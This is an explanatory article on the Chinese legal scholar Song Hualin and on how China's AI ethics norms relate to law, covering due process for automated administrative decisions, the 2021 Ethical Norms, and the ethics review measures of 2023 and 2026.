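# Song Hualin on building AI ethics norms within a rule-of-law framework

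## Song Hualin's starting point in administrative law, and China's first AI ethics documents, 2017 to 2022

Song Hualin (宋华琳) is a Chinese scholar of administrative law, the branch of law that governs what public authorities may do and how people can challenge them. He writes on government regulation, health law and artificial intelligence, including how AI ethics norms should relate to law. These norms are the written principles and guidelines that governments, companies and expert bodies issue on developing, supplying and using AI. Song was born in 1977, received his doctorate in constitutional and administrative law from Zhejiang University in 2006, and was a visiting scholar at Yale Law School. Nankai University Law School's English profile, *Song Hualin* (2016), lists a prize-winning monograph on drug administration law, a seat on the university's biomedical ethics committee and a research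 post at an institute for China's AI strategy. The profile still lists him as vice dean, but he signs the welcome message in Nankai's undergraduate admissions guide, *2026年本科招生报考指南* (2026), as dean of the law school.

### Rules with and without legal force

Chinese AI policy combines soft law and hard law. Soft law means written rules that are meant to guide conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own, such as the eight governance principles for AI that a government-appointed expert committee published in 2019. Hard law means statutes, regulations and other rules that the state can enforce, such as the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, under which regulators can fine companies that misuse personal data in automated decisions.

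Under self-regulation, by contrast, a company or an industry sets and enforces its own rules. In July 2021, for instance, more than 20 universities and AI companies joined an initiative for trustworthy AI that nobody outside the group was responsible for enforcing. Soft rules of either kind can still gain force indirectly when a contract or a statute refers to them.

In Song's field, the rule of law (法治) means that public power and regulation must rest on legal authority, follow fair procedure and be open to challenge. For example, article 41 of the Administrative Penalties Law, as revised in 2021, requires authorities to follow statutes and State Council regulations when they collect evidence by electronic monitoring, such as with traffic cameras. But Li (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, a study of what makes automated administration legitimate, points out that traffic police also run platforms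 that impose some penalties automatically, and that article 41 does not cover these penalties. A lawyer in this tradition will ask what legal authority such a penalty has, even if the camera is accurate.

### The 2018 article on AI in public administration

Song brought these concerns to AI in an article with Meng Limian, also of Nankai's law school, titled *人工智能在行政治理中的作用及其法律控制* ("The role of AI in administrative governance and its legal control") (Song and Meng, 2018). They noted that no AI matched people in all areas, and that a program could replace an official only in a particular field or at a particular step. They wanted systems in which people and machines work together.

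The article covers an agency's work from general rules to individual cases. When officials draft rules, software can search existing law, sort and summarise public comments, and help to answer them. Song and Meng saw room for improvement in the replies, because Chinese agencies seldom told commenters what had happened to their suggestions. Software can also check drafts. From 2014 the legislative affairs commission of Tianjin's municipal people's congress used a commercial platform that compared documents with a list of sensitive words and a database of laws. The program flagged the words and displayed the relevant provisions, and staff made the legal comparison themselves.

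For policy formation, the main attraction is modelling. An agency can simulate several options and compare their estimated costs and likely effects before it commits to one.

The most concrete cases concern inspection and enforcement. In early 2018 Shanghai's food and drug regulator analysed data from online ordering platforms, picked out a first batch of fashionable takeaway restaurants that looked risky, and sent inspectors, who found that some were badly managed or had no licence. For traffic violations, the software itself identified the offence from camera data, though police reviewed the record before issuing a penalty notice. Song and Meng expected that agencies could eventually load legal provisions, guidelines on discretion, procedures and document templates into one system and use it to issue automated decisions.

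Administrative lawyers distinguish bound decisions, where the law dictates the outcome once the facts are clear, from discretionary ones, where the official chooses whether to act and how. Agencies were using AI mostly for fact-finding and bound decisions. Song and Meng warned that even a bound decision can depend on an open-ended term, such as "public interest" or "special hardship", that someone has to weigh in the individual case. They saw a greater risk in discretionary decisions, where an official may reduce a complicated case to a few parameters, feed them in, and accept the result mechanically. They concluded that where the law calls for individual judgment, AI should help prepare the decision but not make it.

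Part of that argument is outdated because it relied on what software could do in 2018, and language models now handle open-ended terms far better. But the law still entrusts the choice to an agency, which has to answer for it. It is also hard for an office to keep preparing a decision separate from making one. Liu (2022), in *行政裁量中的技术控制*, a study of digital tools for administrative discretion, recounts that the State Council's General Office called in January 2019 for software to help officials exercise discretion. Liu says such tools make results more consistent but expects officials to come to depend on them. If they do, a formally advisory system would in effect be deciding cases.

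Song and Meng named four risks. Discrimination can enter through the algorithm, when designers give some factor undue weight or build in their own prejudices. It can also enter through unrepresentative data, and their example was Google's photo software, which had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They counted both hacking and physical harm as security risks, and insisted that people keep control of systems that act with some autonomy. They were concerned about privacy because AI lets an agency extract more from the records it already holds.

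The remaining risk, and the one an administrative lawyer is most likely to notice, is that government itself may lose control. Companies design the systems, and the officials who use them may not understand the algorithms or even know how some decisions were made. Internet platforms also accumulate data, wealth and a share of public power, with no clear mechanism of public accountability. Song and Meng wanted designers and operators to explain to the agency how a system works and which factors it uses. They also wanted officials to learn enough to help choose the data and correct the algorithm.

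Their general remedy was due process (正当程序), the fair procedure that must accompany any use of public power. They wanted agencies and suppliers to disclose how they developed and validated an algorithm, keep operating records, and publish new information as the system learns. Song and Meng did not call for full publication of code and data, which could expose personal information and trade secrets, endanger national security, and help people get around the system. Before relying on a system, an agency should test it for bias and for conflict with laws, regulations and ethics norms. This mention of ethics norms is brief and predates China's national AI principles by some months, but it already gives such norms a role in a legal procedure.

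The duty to give reasons matters most to the person affected, and it applies especially when an automated decision harms somebody's interests. The agency then has to explain which factors counted and how heavily, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, and why similar cases came out differently. The explanation should cover the particular decision and its causes, but it can leave out most of the engineering. A decision without adequate reasons may be invalid or open to revocation.

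In a hypothetical case, a woman applies online for a permit to open a small restaurant, and the system refuses within a minute: "conditions not met". The Administrative License Law (*中华人民共和国行政许可法*, 2003), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, already lets her state her case, seek administrative review and sue, and it requires the agency to give reasons for a refusal. But this one-line refusal doesn't tell her what to contest. Song and Meng's approach would require the agency to tell her, for example, that the size of her kitchen decided the matter, that an old complaint against her counted for little, and that she would have got the permit with two more square metres. She could then check the floor plan and find that the software had mistaken part of the kitchen for a storeroom. If the refusal had depended on "public interest", an official would have had to weigh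 it.

However, the agency gives its reasons with the decision, and the affected party might prefer to be heard beforehand. Zhang (2025), writing on the legal risks of digital regulation in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, proposes that the software include a fixed step at which the agency hears the party.

A larger gap concerns legal authority. Song and Meng left the decision to adopt AI to the agency's discretion and placed their safeguards around the resulting system. Later writers put legal authority first. Li accepts an agency's own review only for systems that stay within its existing legal mandate. For systems that replace officials, Li requires the consent of the person concerned when they grant benefits, which would seem to cover the restaurant permit, and fresh legal authorisation when they impose burdens. Fu (2025), in *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构*, sorts fully automated decisions by type and reserves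 the strictest requirement of statutory authority for systems built on machine learning. Compared with these proposals, the 2018 article is demanding about procedure but rather permissive about authority. Song and Meng called it a preliminary study and left open who bears responsibility when a system errs and what remedy the injured person has.

### The policy and ethics documents

The 2018 article dealt mainly with the state's use of AI. The documents that form the background to Song's later argument about ethics norms apply much more broadly, to those who build, sell or use the technology, but are far less binding.

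The earliest of these documents is *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which the State Council, China's cabinet, addressed to provincial governments, ministries and the institutions under its direct control. The Chinese text, republished by CICPA, the national accountants' institute, set a goal of having initial ethics norms, policies and regulations in some fields by 2020. China was to have a first system of AI laws, regulations and ethics norms by 2025 and a more complete one by 2030. The government therefore planned ethics norms and law side by side from the outset, without requiring either to be finished first. The plan left the choice of technical routes largely to companies but made writing ethics rules a government task.

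China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an entry on a legal information site, classes the plan as government policy, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) describes it as "aspirational". A company can hardly breach such a document, and a ministry that misses a target answers to its superiors. The plan's date for a first system of AI law has passed. China has data and algorithm rules that count towards that system, but no general AI statute. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), a June article on the design of such a law, reports that the state has said it will take the drafting forward.

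The governance principles of June 2019 came from an expert committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had invited scholars of public administration, computer science, ethics and other fields to form. The committee published the principles in its own name and addressed them to all parties involved in developing AI. The eight principles include fairness, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, and "agile governance", which means finding and dealing with risks as they arise. Most are too general for anyone to say with confidence that a given product violates them, and there is no penalty for violations.

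Two years later the same committee, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, tried to be more specific in its Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021, which *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* reproduces in full. The Norms apply to individuals, companies and other organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. They set six basic requirements, covering human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, human control, responsibility, and ethical literacy, and eighteen specific ones divided among the four kinds of activity. Some of the specific requirements are concrete enough to check. For example, suppliers should tell users clearly when a product uses AI and give them a simple way to leave the AI mode. Developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms, but the committee did not specify who should carry out the review or how.

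One of the requirements for managers is that those who govern AI should define the limits of their powers and regulate the conditions and procedures for using them, so that misuse does not harm people's lawful rights. This resembles standard administrative law and repeats the rule-of-law demand of the 2018 article, but as an ethical norm with no means of enforcement.

The committee often phrased the norms as commands, using "must not" and "strictly forbidden", but it attached no penalty to any article. It had no power to do so, since Chinese law allows only legislatures and certain government bodies to establish administrative penalties. An offender faces a legal penalty only if the prohibition repeats existing law, as with the theft of personal information, and otherwise faces criticism at most. The committee made itself responsible for interpreting the norms and guiding their implementation,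 and it invited government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more detailed ones.

In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The offices addressed the document to party and government bodies nationwide and, through them, to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. It covers the life sciences, medicine and AI, and says that organisations working in these fields should set up an ethics committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas.

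This document is the first to set out consequences for violations. Regulators, funders and employers are to take measures such as stopping the project, recovering the grant, withdrawing honours or temporarily barring the violator from publicly funded research. Officials and party members also face discipline. These measures must be taken "in accordance with laws and rules", so a regulator that wants to punish a private company still needs a power granted by some other text. The two offices evidently saw the need for such texts, because they also called for research on legislation and for turning important ethics norms into national law. The 2023 ethics review measures followed from that programme.

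## Song's case for placing AI ethics norms within law

In 2018, Song and Meng proposed a test for systems that an agency intends to rely on. The test left open who should write ethics norms, what should happen to a company that ignores them, and when the state should turn a norm into law. Song appears to have taken up these questions in later articles on ethics norms and on the structure of AI legislation, but nothing below draws on those articles. Apart from references to the 2018 work, the arguments below come from other scholars working on the same problem.

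### What ethics norms can do that statutes cannot

Speed is the usual argument for soft law. A legislature may need years to agree on a statute, while AI products change within months. Zeng, Liang and Zhang (2024) cite the EU's AI Act as an example in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, a study of how soft and hard law should work together. The Act's drafters had sorted AI systems into four levels of risk before the arrival of general-purpose models, which people could put to almost any use. The EU added rules for such models before it adopted the Act in 2024, so the example is better evidence that legislatures respond late than that they fail to respond.

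Shen Kui (2024), in *论软法的实施机制*, an article on how soft law takes effect, adds that "artificial intelligence" covers too many techniques for one uniform statute to fit. Shen cites two researchers at Tohoku University in Japan who studied care robots and found that a robot that helps someone bathe raises different ethical problems from one that helps someone walk. A statute can require privacy protection for both, but someone still has to work out what that means for a camera in a bathroom.

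Soft law also leaves room for trial and error. The engineers' association IEEE, for example, identified 120 ethical issues in autonomous systems and offered companies recommendations to choose from. Norms can spread across borders without a treaty, whereas EU law directly binds only companies that want to enter the EU market.

Neither article treats ethics norms as a substitute for statutes. Zeng and colleagues call soft law a "ferryman" that carries rules into hard law once people have tried them. Song and Meng's test fits this view fairly well, since it would make agencies ask about problems that no legislature has yet addressed.

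### Why voluntary codes go unheeded

Shen describes an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字), in which organisations put a great deal of work into writing AI ethics norms and get little compliance in return. By April 2020 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch had collected more than 160 sets of guidelines from around the world, and only 10 had any means of enforcement. Zeng and colleagues cite an Arizona State University survey of 634 soft-law programmes, which found that about 60 percent had no published enforcement mechanism. That share is much lower than in AlgorithmWatch's collection, perhaps because the two groups defined enforcement mechanisms differently.

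Shen also relies on an experiment at North Carolina State University. Researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that required ethical decisions. They told some participants to use the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and did not show it to the rest. Answers did not differ significantly between those who had the code and those who didn't. Shen takes this as confirmation that ethics norms have no real influence on software development, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The participants answered multiple-choice questions, and nobody was going to check their work against the code. The result is good evidence that a code has little effect by itself, but it doesn't show whether the same code would have more effect if someone checked compliance.

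Law could remove some of the seven causes that Shen gives for the deficit but would have little effect on others. Nobody can enforce the norms, their wording is abstract, and so many bodies publish them that a company cannot easily tell which to follow. A legislature can choose one version, make it precise and attach a penalty. It can also strengthen the incentive to comply, whose weakness is probably the most important cause. A company that spends three months testing its product for bias may lose the market to a competitor that skips the tests. If the law requires both to run them, testing no longer puts the careful company at a disadvantage.

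The other causes are harder to remove through legislation. Developers may build privacy-protecting techniques with data they gathered by invading people's privacy, which Shen calls a compliance paradox. Business and science follow their own logic, and ethical demands from outside have little effect on them. Shen borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of such ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airliner. Finally, governments and companies treat the advance of AI as inevitable and assume that society can only adapt to it. If the people who draft an AI statute believe that too, their statute may well have just as little effect.

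Writing in late 2023, Zeng and two colleagues looked for evidence of compliance in China. Alibaba, Tencent and the facial-recognition company Megvii had all set up ethics committees, but the scholars found no published review cases or transparency reports. A company may review its projects carefully and publish nothing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Yang and Du's article on "ethics washing", *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理*, defines the practice by an insincere motive and a false result. Regulators would do better to focus on the result, because they can compare a company's promises with its conduct without proving what its managers intended.

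Shen thinks the codes have some value. Google has published annual reports on its AI principles, though no neutral party has fully assessed them. A more convincing example is the "datasheet", a standard form that the researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues devised for makers of training datasets to record the data's source, processing and intended use. Microsoft, Google and IBM began testing it internally. It presumably helped that the form lists what engineers should record, which a principle such as "fairness" does not.

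Public pressure can also work. In 2019 Google dissolved an AI ethics board little more than a week after forming it, because thousands of employees objected to some of the outside members. But Shen's examples of protest are all American, and Shen concedes that such pressure depends on open media, on employees being free to object, and on customers who care and can buy elsewhere. The case for legal enforcement is stronger where these conditions are lacking.

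### When a norm should become binding

Between a purely voluntary code and a statute there are several ways to give a norm effect, which Shen sorts into six groups:

- organisations that promote the norms and monitor compliance
- pressure from the public, employees and supervisory bodies
- rewards, such as certification, government purchasing and research funding
- design methods that bring ethical checks into software development
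- benchmarks that translate a broad principle for one kind of product
- links between the norm and hard law

Only the last group is law in the strict sense, but some of the rewards also involve public power. If government offices buy only certified systems, a company that depends on state contracts has no real choice about certification. Shen also suggests lighter supervision for companies with a good compliance record, and Zeng and colleagues would consider reducing or waiving their penalties. An administrative lawyer would want these benefits to have a legal basis, published criteria, and a way for companies to challenge refusals. Both articles give little detail on these safeguards.

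Shen and Zeng and colleagues also describe the role of soft law in enforcement differently. Shen notes that the US Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's failure to keep its public ethics commitments as an unfair or deceptive practice. Zeng and colleagues say that soft law can neither serve as a basis for enforcement nor guide a court's discretion. The two positions are compatible because the Commission enforces a statute against deception and uses the company's code as evidence of what it promised. This route doesn't work against a company that has no code, or whose code is too vague to contain a promise.

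Zeng and colleagues would turn norms into statutes or regulations once the soft law is "mature", but they do not explain how to recognise maturity. *人工智能伦理的法律性质*, an article on the legal nature of AI ethics, offers something closer to a test. It compares AI with biomedicine and identifies three constraints on making AI ethics into law: whether engineers can build the moral rule into the technology, how far the rule depends on the setting, and whether compliance can follow a procedure tied to the technical process.

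In the 2021 Ethical Norms, the norm that suppliers should tell users when a product uses AI does well on all three counts, and an inspector can quickly check the notice. The norm on promoting human welfare does badly, and principles like it should remain non-binding. If an agency could fine companies for breaching such a principle, they would have to guess beforehand what it required, and the agency would decide afterwards what it had meant, which is what the rule of law is supposed to prevent.

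Rules on labelling AI-generated content show that hard law and soft rules can influence each other. After the government required labels in its 2023 measures on generative AI, the platforms Zhihu, Douyin and Xiaohongshu wrote their own labelling rules and developed labelling tools. Zeng and colleagues expected this practice to inform national technical standards. In 2025, the Cyberspace Administration and three other departments issued detailed labelling measures, along with a mandatory national standard.

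Legal rules and national standards sometimes don't match. The 2021 trial provisions on car data treated heart rhythm as a biometric identifier, although the national standards on biometrics did not. Zeng and colleagues want legislators to cite existing standards instead of writing their own definitions. That would make the definitions more consistent, but it would also let the people who write the standards decide part of the law.

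### Who writes the norms, and what limits them

Zeng and colleagues start from the principle that a public body may do only what the law authorises. They worry about regulators who use soft law to achieve hard regulation. For example, a ministry might publish a guideline recommending that developers have each new model examined by an outside expert, and officials might then delay processing the registration papers of every company that has not done so. Companies will obey the guideline even though it carries no penalty.

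China's Legislation Law bars a ministry from imposing new duties, even by formal rule, without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order. A company that sues over the registration can also ask the court to examine the guideline itself under the Administrative Litigation Law. This review covers only documents issued by State Council departments, local governments and their departments. It does not cover documents from the expert committee that published the 2021 Ethical Norms, even though a ministry assembled that committee. If officials relied on the committee's norms, the company could still argue that their decision had no legal basis, but it might not get a court to review the norms.

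Because companies know their products best, Zeng and colleagues would have them set the technical indicators and run their own ethics committees. In return, companies should publish review cases and an annual report, and outside auditors or certifiers should examine their systems. A company can also bind others by contract, as Megvii does by requiring buyers of its technology to follow its ethics rules. But people inside a company may be unable to restrain it. Shen recounts that in 2020 Google dismissed Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, over a paper critical of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned.

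Industry associations pose a problem because their members compete with one another. In July 2023 the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers and sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a fair competition pledge that included a promise not to disrupt the market with "abnormal" prices. After members of the public questioned the clause's legality, the association deleted it as contrary to the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law. Large AI developers could similarly agree on a safety standard that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Zeng and colleagues therefore want a fair competition review of association rules. They also complain that standards bodies tend to settle a text among insiders before inviting public comment, which leaves small companies with little say.

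Their most ambitious proposal is that companies, associations and standards bodies should file their soft law with regulators, who would have illegal rules revised or abolished. This would have caught the carmakers' clause. It would also give regulators power over every private code, even though the same scholars already think government has too large a role in standard-setting. A review limited to legality, with stated reasons and a right of appeal, would be easier to defend than one that lets officials improve the content.

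The remaining group is experts, whose authority is the easiest to overestimate. They can say how often a system misidentifies people, but they have no special standing to decide how many misidentifications are acceptable or who should bear them. Shen cites a critique that the Partnership on AI, an industry-led alliance, treats scientists and engineers as the people who make AI happen and everyone else as the people it happens to. Zeng and colleagues want technical and governance experts to take part together with the affected groups. Song and Meng's complaint about unanswered public comments suggests a further check, which is that an expert committee writing norms for a whole industry could reasonably be expected to reply to commenters.

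### What an AI statute would add

Many of these checks need someone with clear authority to apply them, which is a matter for legislation. Dai Xin of Peking University Law School, interviewed in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), wants the statute to focus on a framework with two parts. One would direct the whole industry's attention to important social values, and the other would set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. The legislature would have to say who may define fairness for each product, but would not have to define it itself.

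In the same interview, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants to move the requirements on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment from departmental rules to a higher level of law. The level matters because departmental rules can provide only for warnings, public criticism and limited fines. Revoking a company's licence requires a statute or a State Council regulation.

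Scholars separately dispute whether all this calls for a single AI law. In 2024 the editors introducing *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a forum of legal scholars, reported that most academics now wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei Xiaying (2025) argues that the conditions for a unified law are not yet fully in place. Mei reasons that lawmakers have not finished changing their basic approach, that law's response to technology is limited and delayed, and that a unified law for a new field needs its own subject matter and system. Mei would base that system on the regulation of deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines.

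Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, wants a dedicated AI law because the current rules, scattered across statutes, leave gaps and overlap. Wang would make trustworthiness the law's central purpose, hoping to end the conflict between efficiency, safety and innovation. That may be optimistic, because a legislature that adopts this purpose still has to decide how much testing to require before a product goes on sale, which raises the same conflict again.

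Zhi takes a middle course, favoring sector rules first and a single law once legislators understand the technology, its uses and how regulation works in practice. Mei's and Zhi's caution about a general law has limited effect on ethics norms, because a ministry with the authority can make a particular norm binding through a narrower rule, and a sector statute can do the same. A general law would mainly help with questions that cut across sectors, such as who reviews an expert committee's norms or when good compliance earns lighter supervision. Until one passes, those questions stay with individual agencies.

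### Chinese AI legislation in late 2026

China still has no general AI law. In its legislative plan for the year, published on 11 May 2026, the State Council promised faster work on comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and on separate rules for data, computing power, algorithms and other common elements. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would have to consider any statute, was more cautious in its own plan of the same day. According to Legal Daily, it asked the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, and said it would consider a bill depending on circumstances. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for practitioners, notes that AI legislation was in the Congress's plans for both 2025 and 2026 but that no official draft had come out. Chen (2026) reports in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* that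 on 20 September 2026 Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, was still calling for faster work on a basic law.

Scholars have been quicker to draft an AI law. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led work on a model law that proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Its first version, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), came from a research group that was studying AI ethics review. Zhang, Yang and colleagues wrote a competing draft built around levels of risk, which does not list Song among its drafters. Neither text has official status. The June 2026 article *中國人工智能立法* objects to organising legislation around a list of risks because AI systems differ too much in ability, use and stage of development for legislators to treat them as one thing.

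Meanwhile, the government has continued to regulate one topic at a time. The University of Cologne describes national rules on AI services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules prohibit seven kinds of conduct and exclude customer service and study tools that involve no such interaction. The government also issued trial measures on AI ethics review in April 2026, without waiting for a general law, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft.

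## Ethics review becomes a legal duty, 2023 to 2026

In 2018 Song and Meng wanted an agency to test an AI system for bias, and for conflict with laws and ethics norms, before relying on it. Making such a test routine requires deciding who carries it out, how independent the testers are, which projects they examine and who supervises them. The 2018 article offers general standards for judging those choices, such as disclosure, record-keeping and reasons that the affected person can contest. Song's seat on Nankai's biomedical ethics committee is not evidence of how he would design a committee for AI. Song did not make the comparisons below between the 2018 standards and China's review rules, and the proposals for committees come from the government and other scholars.

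### The 2023 trial measures

In an ethics review (科技伦理审查), a committee examines a research or development project for ethical risk before it starts and while it continues. Medical researchers have long worked under such committees. Since its 2021 revision, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology has required universities, research institutes and companies to conduct ethics reviews of their scientific work. The trial measures on science and technology ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, set out the details. Ten bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the measures in September 2023, effective 1 December. According to the ministry's notice, the ten include the Ministry of Education, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the military's science and technology commission.

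The measures cover projects that study people, use their personal data or use laboratory animals. They also cover other projects that may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The measures apply to a large share of AI development, since training a model on customer records uses personal data.

Far fewer organisations have to set up their own committee. As in the 2022 Opinions, the duty depends on whether the research touches "ethically sensitive areas", which the measures do not define. A committee needs at least seven members, including technical specialists, experts in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. The organisation must provide staff, offices and money, and take effective steps to keep the committee independent. But the measures set no minimum share of outsiders, so a company could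 probably comply with one outsider among seven. The company also funds the committee that may block its product.

The researchers first assess the risks themselves. If the project falls within the measures, its leader applies to the committee with the research plan, the precautions against ethical risks, the funding and data sources, and any consent forms. An organisation without a suitable committee must ask another organisation's committee, in writing, to do the review. At least five members attend the meeting. Two-thirds of those present must agree on the decision, which is normally made within 30 days. The committee can approve the project, approve it once the applicant has made changes, ask for changes and a fresh review, or refuse it. Two members can review a low-risk project, but if there is any doubt or disagreement, the case goes to a full meeting. After approval, the committee generally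 checks the project at least once a year and can suspend it.

A committee that refuses a project has to give reasons, and the applicant can appeal. This comes close to the fair procedure that Song and Meng wanted from agencies in 2018, except that the appeal goes back to the same committee.

For some projects, the committee's approval is only a preliminary step. Expert re-review (专家复核) is a second examination by specialists from outside the committee, and it applies to a government list of higher-risk work. Four of the seven categories on the 2023 list are biomedical, such as research that introduces human stem cells into animal embryos. The other three concern AI:

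- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The provincial authority or the responsible ministry forms a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may belong to the original committee. The panel checks whether the committee's first opinion complied with the rules and assessed the risks reasonably, taking into account China's technological development. The committee then makes the final decision in line with the panel's opinion and checks the project about every six months. The medical ethics journal commentary *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin, 2024) counts the list and the expert panels among the main innovations of the 2023 measures.

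Breaches include forging an approval, starting work without one, going beyond its terms and obstructing the review. The organisation investigates its own staff first. If the organisation or its head is the suspect, the case goes to the department above it. If there is no such department, as is usual for a private company, the case goes to the provincial science department.

The measures contain no fines of their own because the ministries issued them as a numbered notice, not a ministerial order, and a notice of this rank cannot create penalties. They refer instead to other laws, such as the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which allows authorities to order corrections, recover public funding and confiscate unlawful gains.

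### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 measures

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate rules for AI on 7 August 2025. The final trial measures on AI ethics review and services, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), are dated 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported that the ministry announced them on 3 April on behalf of ten government departments. The measures took effect on the day of issue, apparently two weeks before the public heard of them. An administrative lawyer would object that people cannot follow a rule they have not seen.

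Under the draft, only "units with the conditions" (有条件的单位) had to have a committee. A commentary in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2025) welcomed committees as a way to build ethics into an organisation's structure and working procedures. But the draft's wording could have let a company avoid having one by citing a lack of staff or money, however risky its product was. The final version drops the phrase and refers to the 2023 measures, so the duty again depends on whether the research is ethically sensitive. A later article sets out where organisations without a committee should go for review, which is hard to reconcile with reading the new article as requiring a committee in every organisation whose AI work falls within the measures.

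Organisations without an ethics committee can use a service centre, which a provincial authority or ministry sets up within an existing organisation. Those whose committee cannot handle a particular review may also use one, and developers without an employer must. The centres need full-time staff and work under government supervision. The draft would have allowed the same centre to review a project for a client and then re-review it for the government, but the final version forbids this. It does not specify how the centres earn their money, and a centre that depends on fees has a reason to please its clients.

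The drafters also added privacy to the list of review topics, where it now has its own heading alongside human welfare, fairness, control, transparency and traceable responsibility. Reviewers must ask, for example, how the developer chose the training data and whether users can intervene in the system's basic operations. But the drafters weakened the requirements for the application itself. The draft, in CSET's translation, required developers to assess the risks of "intended use, misuse, and abuse", while the final version mentions only the risks of the expected application. A committee can still ask about misuse, but developers no longer have to raise it themselves.

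Applicants also have only three working days to object, whereas in 2023 there was no deadline for appeals. If the objection is well-founded, the committee or centre must decide again within seven working days. The AI measures, like the draft, keep the 30-day limit for an ordinary decision.

The list for expert re-review has the same three AI categories as in 2023, according to an explainer in the industry newspaper 中国电子报. Centrally owned state companies, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the responsible ministry, and everyone else applies to the province. The list includes public opinion, which shows that "ethics" here includes political control. CSET describes the draft as a way to confirm that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the Party-led social order.

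A project can be exempt from expert re-review if it already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), recommendation algorithms or generative AI, provided that the regulator examines ethics in that process. The 2023 measures had a similar exemption but named only administrative approval. Services that can mobilise public opinion often have to file their algorithms with the internet regulator, so many projects in that category may never reach an expert panel. Whether this weakens the system depends on how seriously the regulator takes ethics when it handles a filing.

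The 2026 measures have the same low legal rank as those of 2023 and again create no penalties. The final version names more laws under which authorities can punish a breach, adding the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law to the science law named in the draft. These additions help when a company has, for example, collected personal data unlawfully, but are less useful when it handles data lawfully and skips the review.

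### An emotion-recognition system under three sets of rules

Suppose a private company with sixty employees in Chengdu develops a camera system for city buses. The software reads the driver's face and voice and alerts the control room when the driver seems angry or distressed. In a later version, the software itself slows the bus.

Under the 2021 Ethical Norms, the company should respect the drivers' right to consent to the use of their data. Drivers should be able to decline the system, leave it at any time or stop it, and the company should offer an alternative where needed, for instance to a driver with facial paralysis. These terms are generous, particularly for an employee who might lose shifts by refusing. But the Norms come without enforcement, according to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), so a driver whose wishes the company ignored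 would have to rely on other laws, such as the rules on personal data.

From December 2023, the company needs a committee's approval before it records any drivers. It would struggle to deny that reading people's emotions at work is ethically sensitive, so it should set up its own committee. The members would look at how the company recruits drivers for its tests, whether the consent form explains the risks clearly, and what happens to the recordings.

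The first version probably doesn't need expert re-review, because it measures emotions, while the list covers systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect emotions. The version that slows the bus probably does need it, because it makes its own decisions in a setting where people can get hurt. The list covers physical danger better than intrusion, so a system that scored every driver's mood all day and sent the results to the personnel office might never go before the expert panel.

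Under the 2026 measures, the company has to describe its algorithm, data sources, test methods and intended users. The reviewers might ask whether the training data included older drivers, whether the software works in darkness or when the driver wears sunglasses, and whether the driver can override the braking. They would also check that the system keeps logs that would let an investigator trace a mistake. If the company's own committee cannot judge these questions, a service centre can do the review. Sichuan province would then organise the expert panel for the later version, and a centre that had done the first review could not take part in the second.

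Some of the drivers' interests still get little protection. The bus operator might use the anger scores to decide whom to dismiss, a kind of misuse that the draft would have made the company assess. If the committee approves the system anyway, the drivers can report a suspected breach, but only the company has a right to appeal the decision. Song and Meng's duty to give reasons would not solve this, because they wrote it for government agencies, but it does show the need for an explanation addressed to the person affected.

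The measures also apply mainly to research and development. An operator that buys the finished system and installs it unchanged may not need a review, although the 2021 Norms apply to users as well as developers.

### Review in practice

Making review compulsory does not ensure that committees do it carefully. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University, complains in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, an article on the design of AI ethics review, that reviews in China are often a formality or exist only on paper. Zhao blames confusion about what review is for. In Zhao's view it is meant to control risk, but reviewers apply non-binding social norms and make a moral judgment about whether a project is reasonable. Until the rules settle the purpose of review, Zhao argues, its scope, standards and procedure will stay vague.

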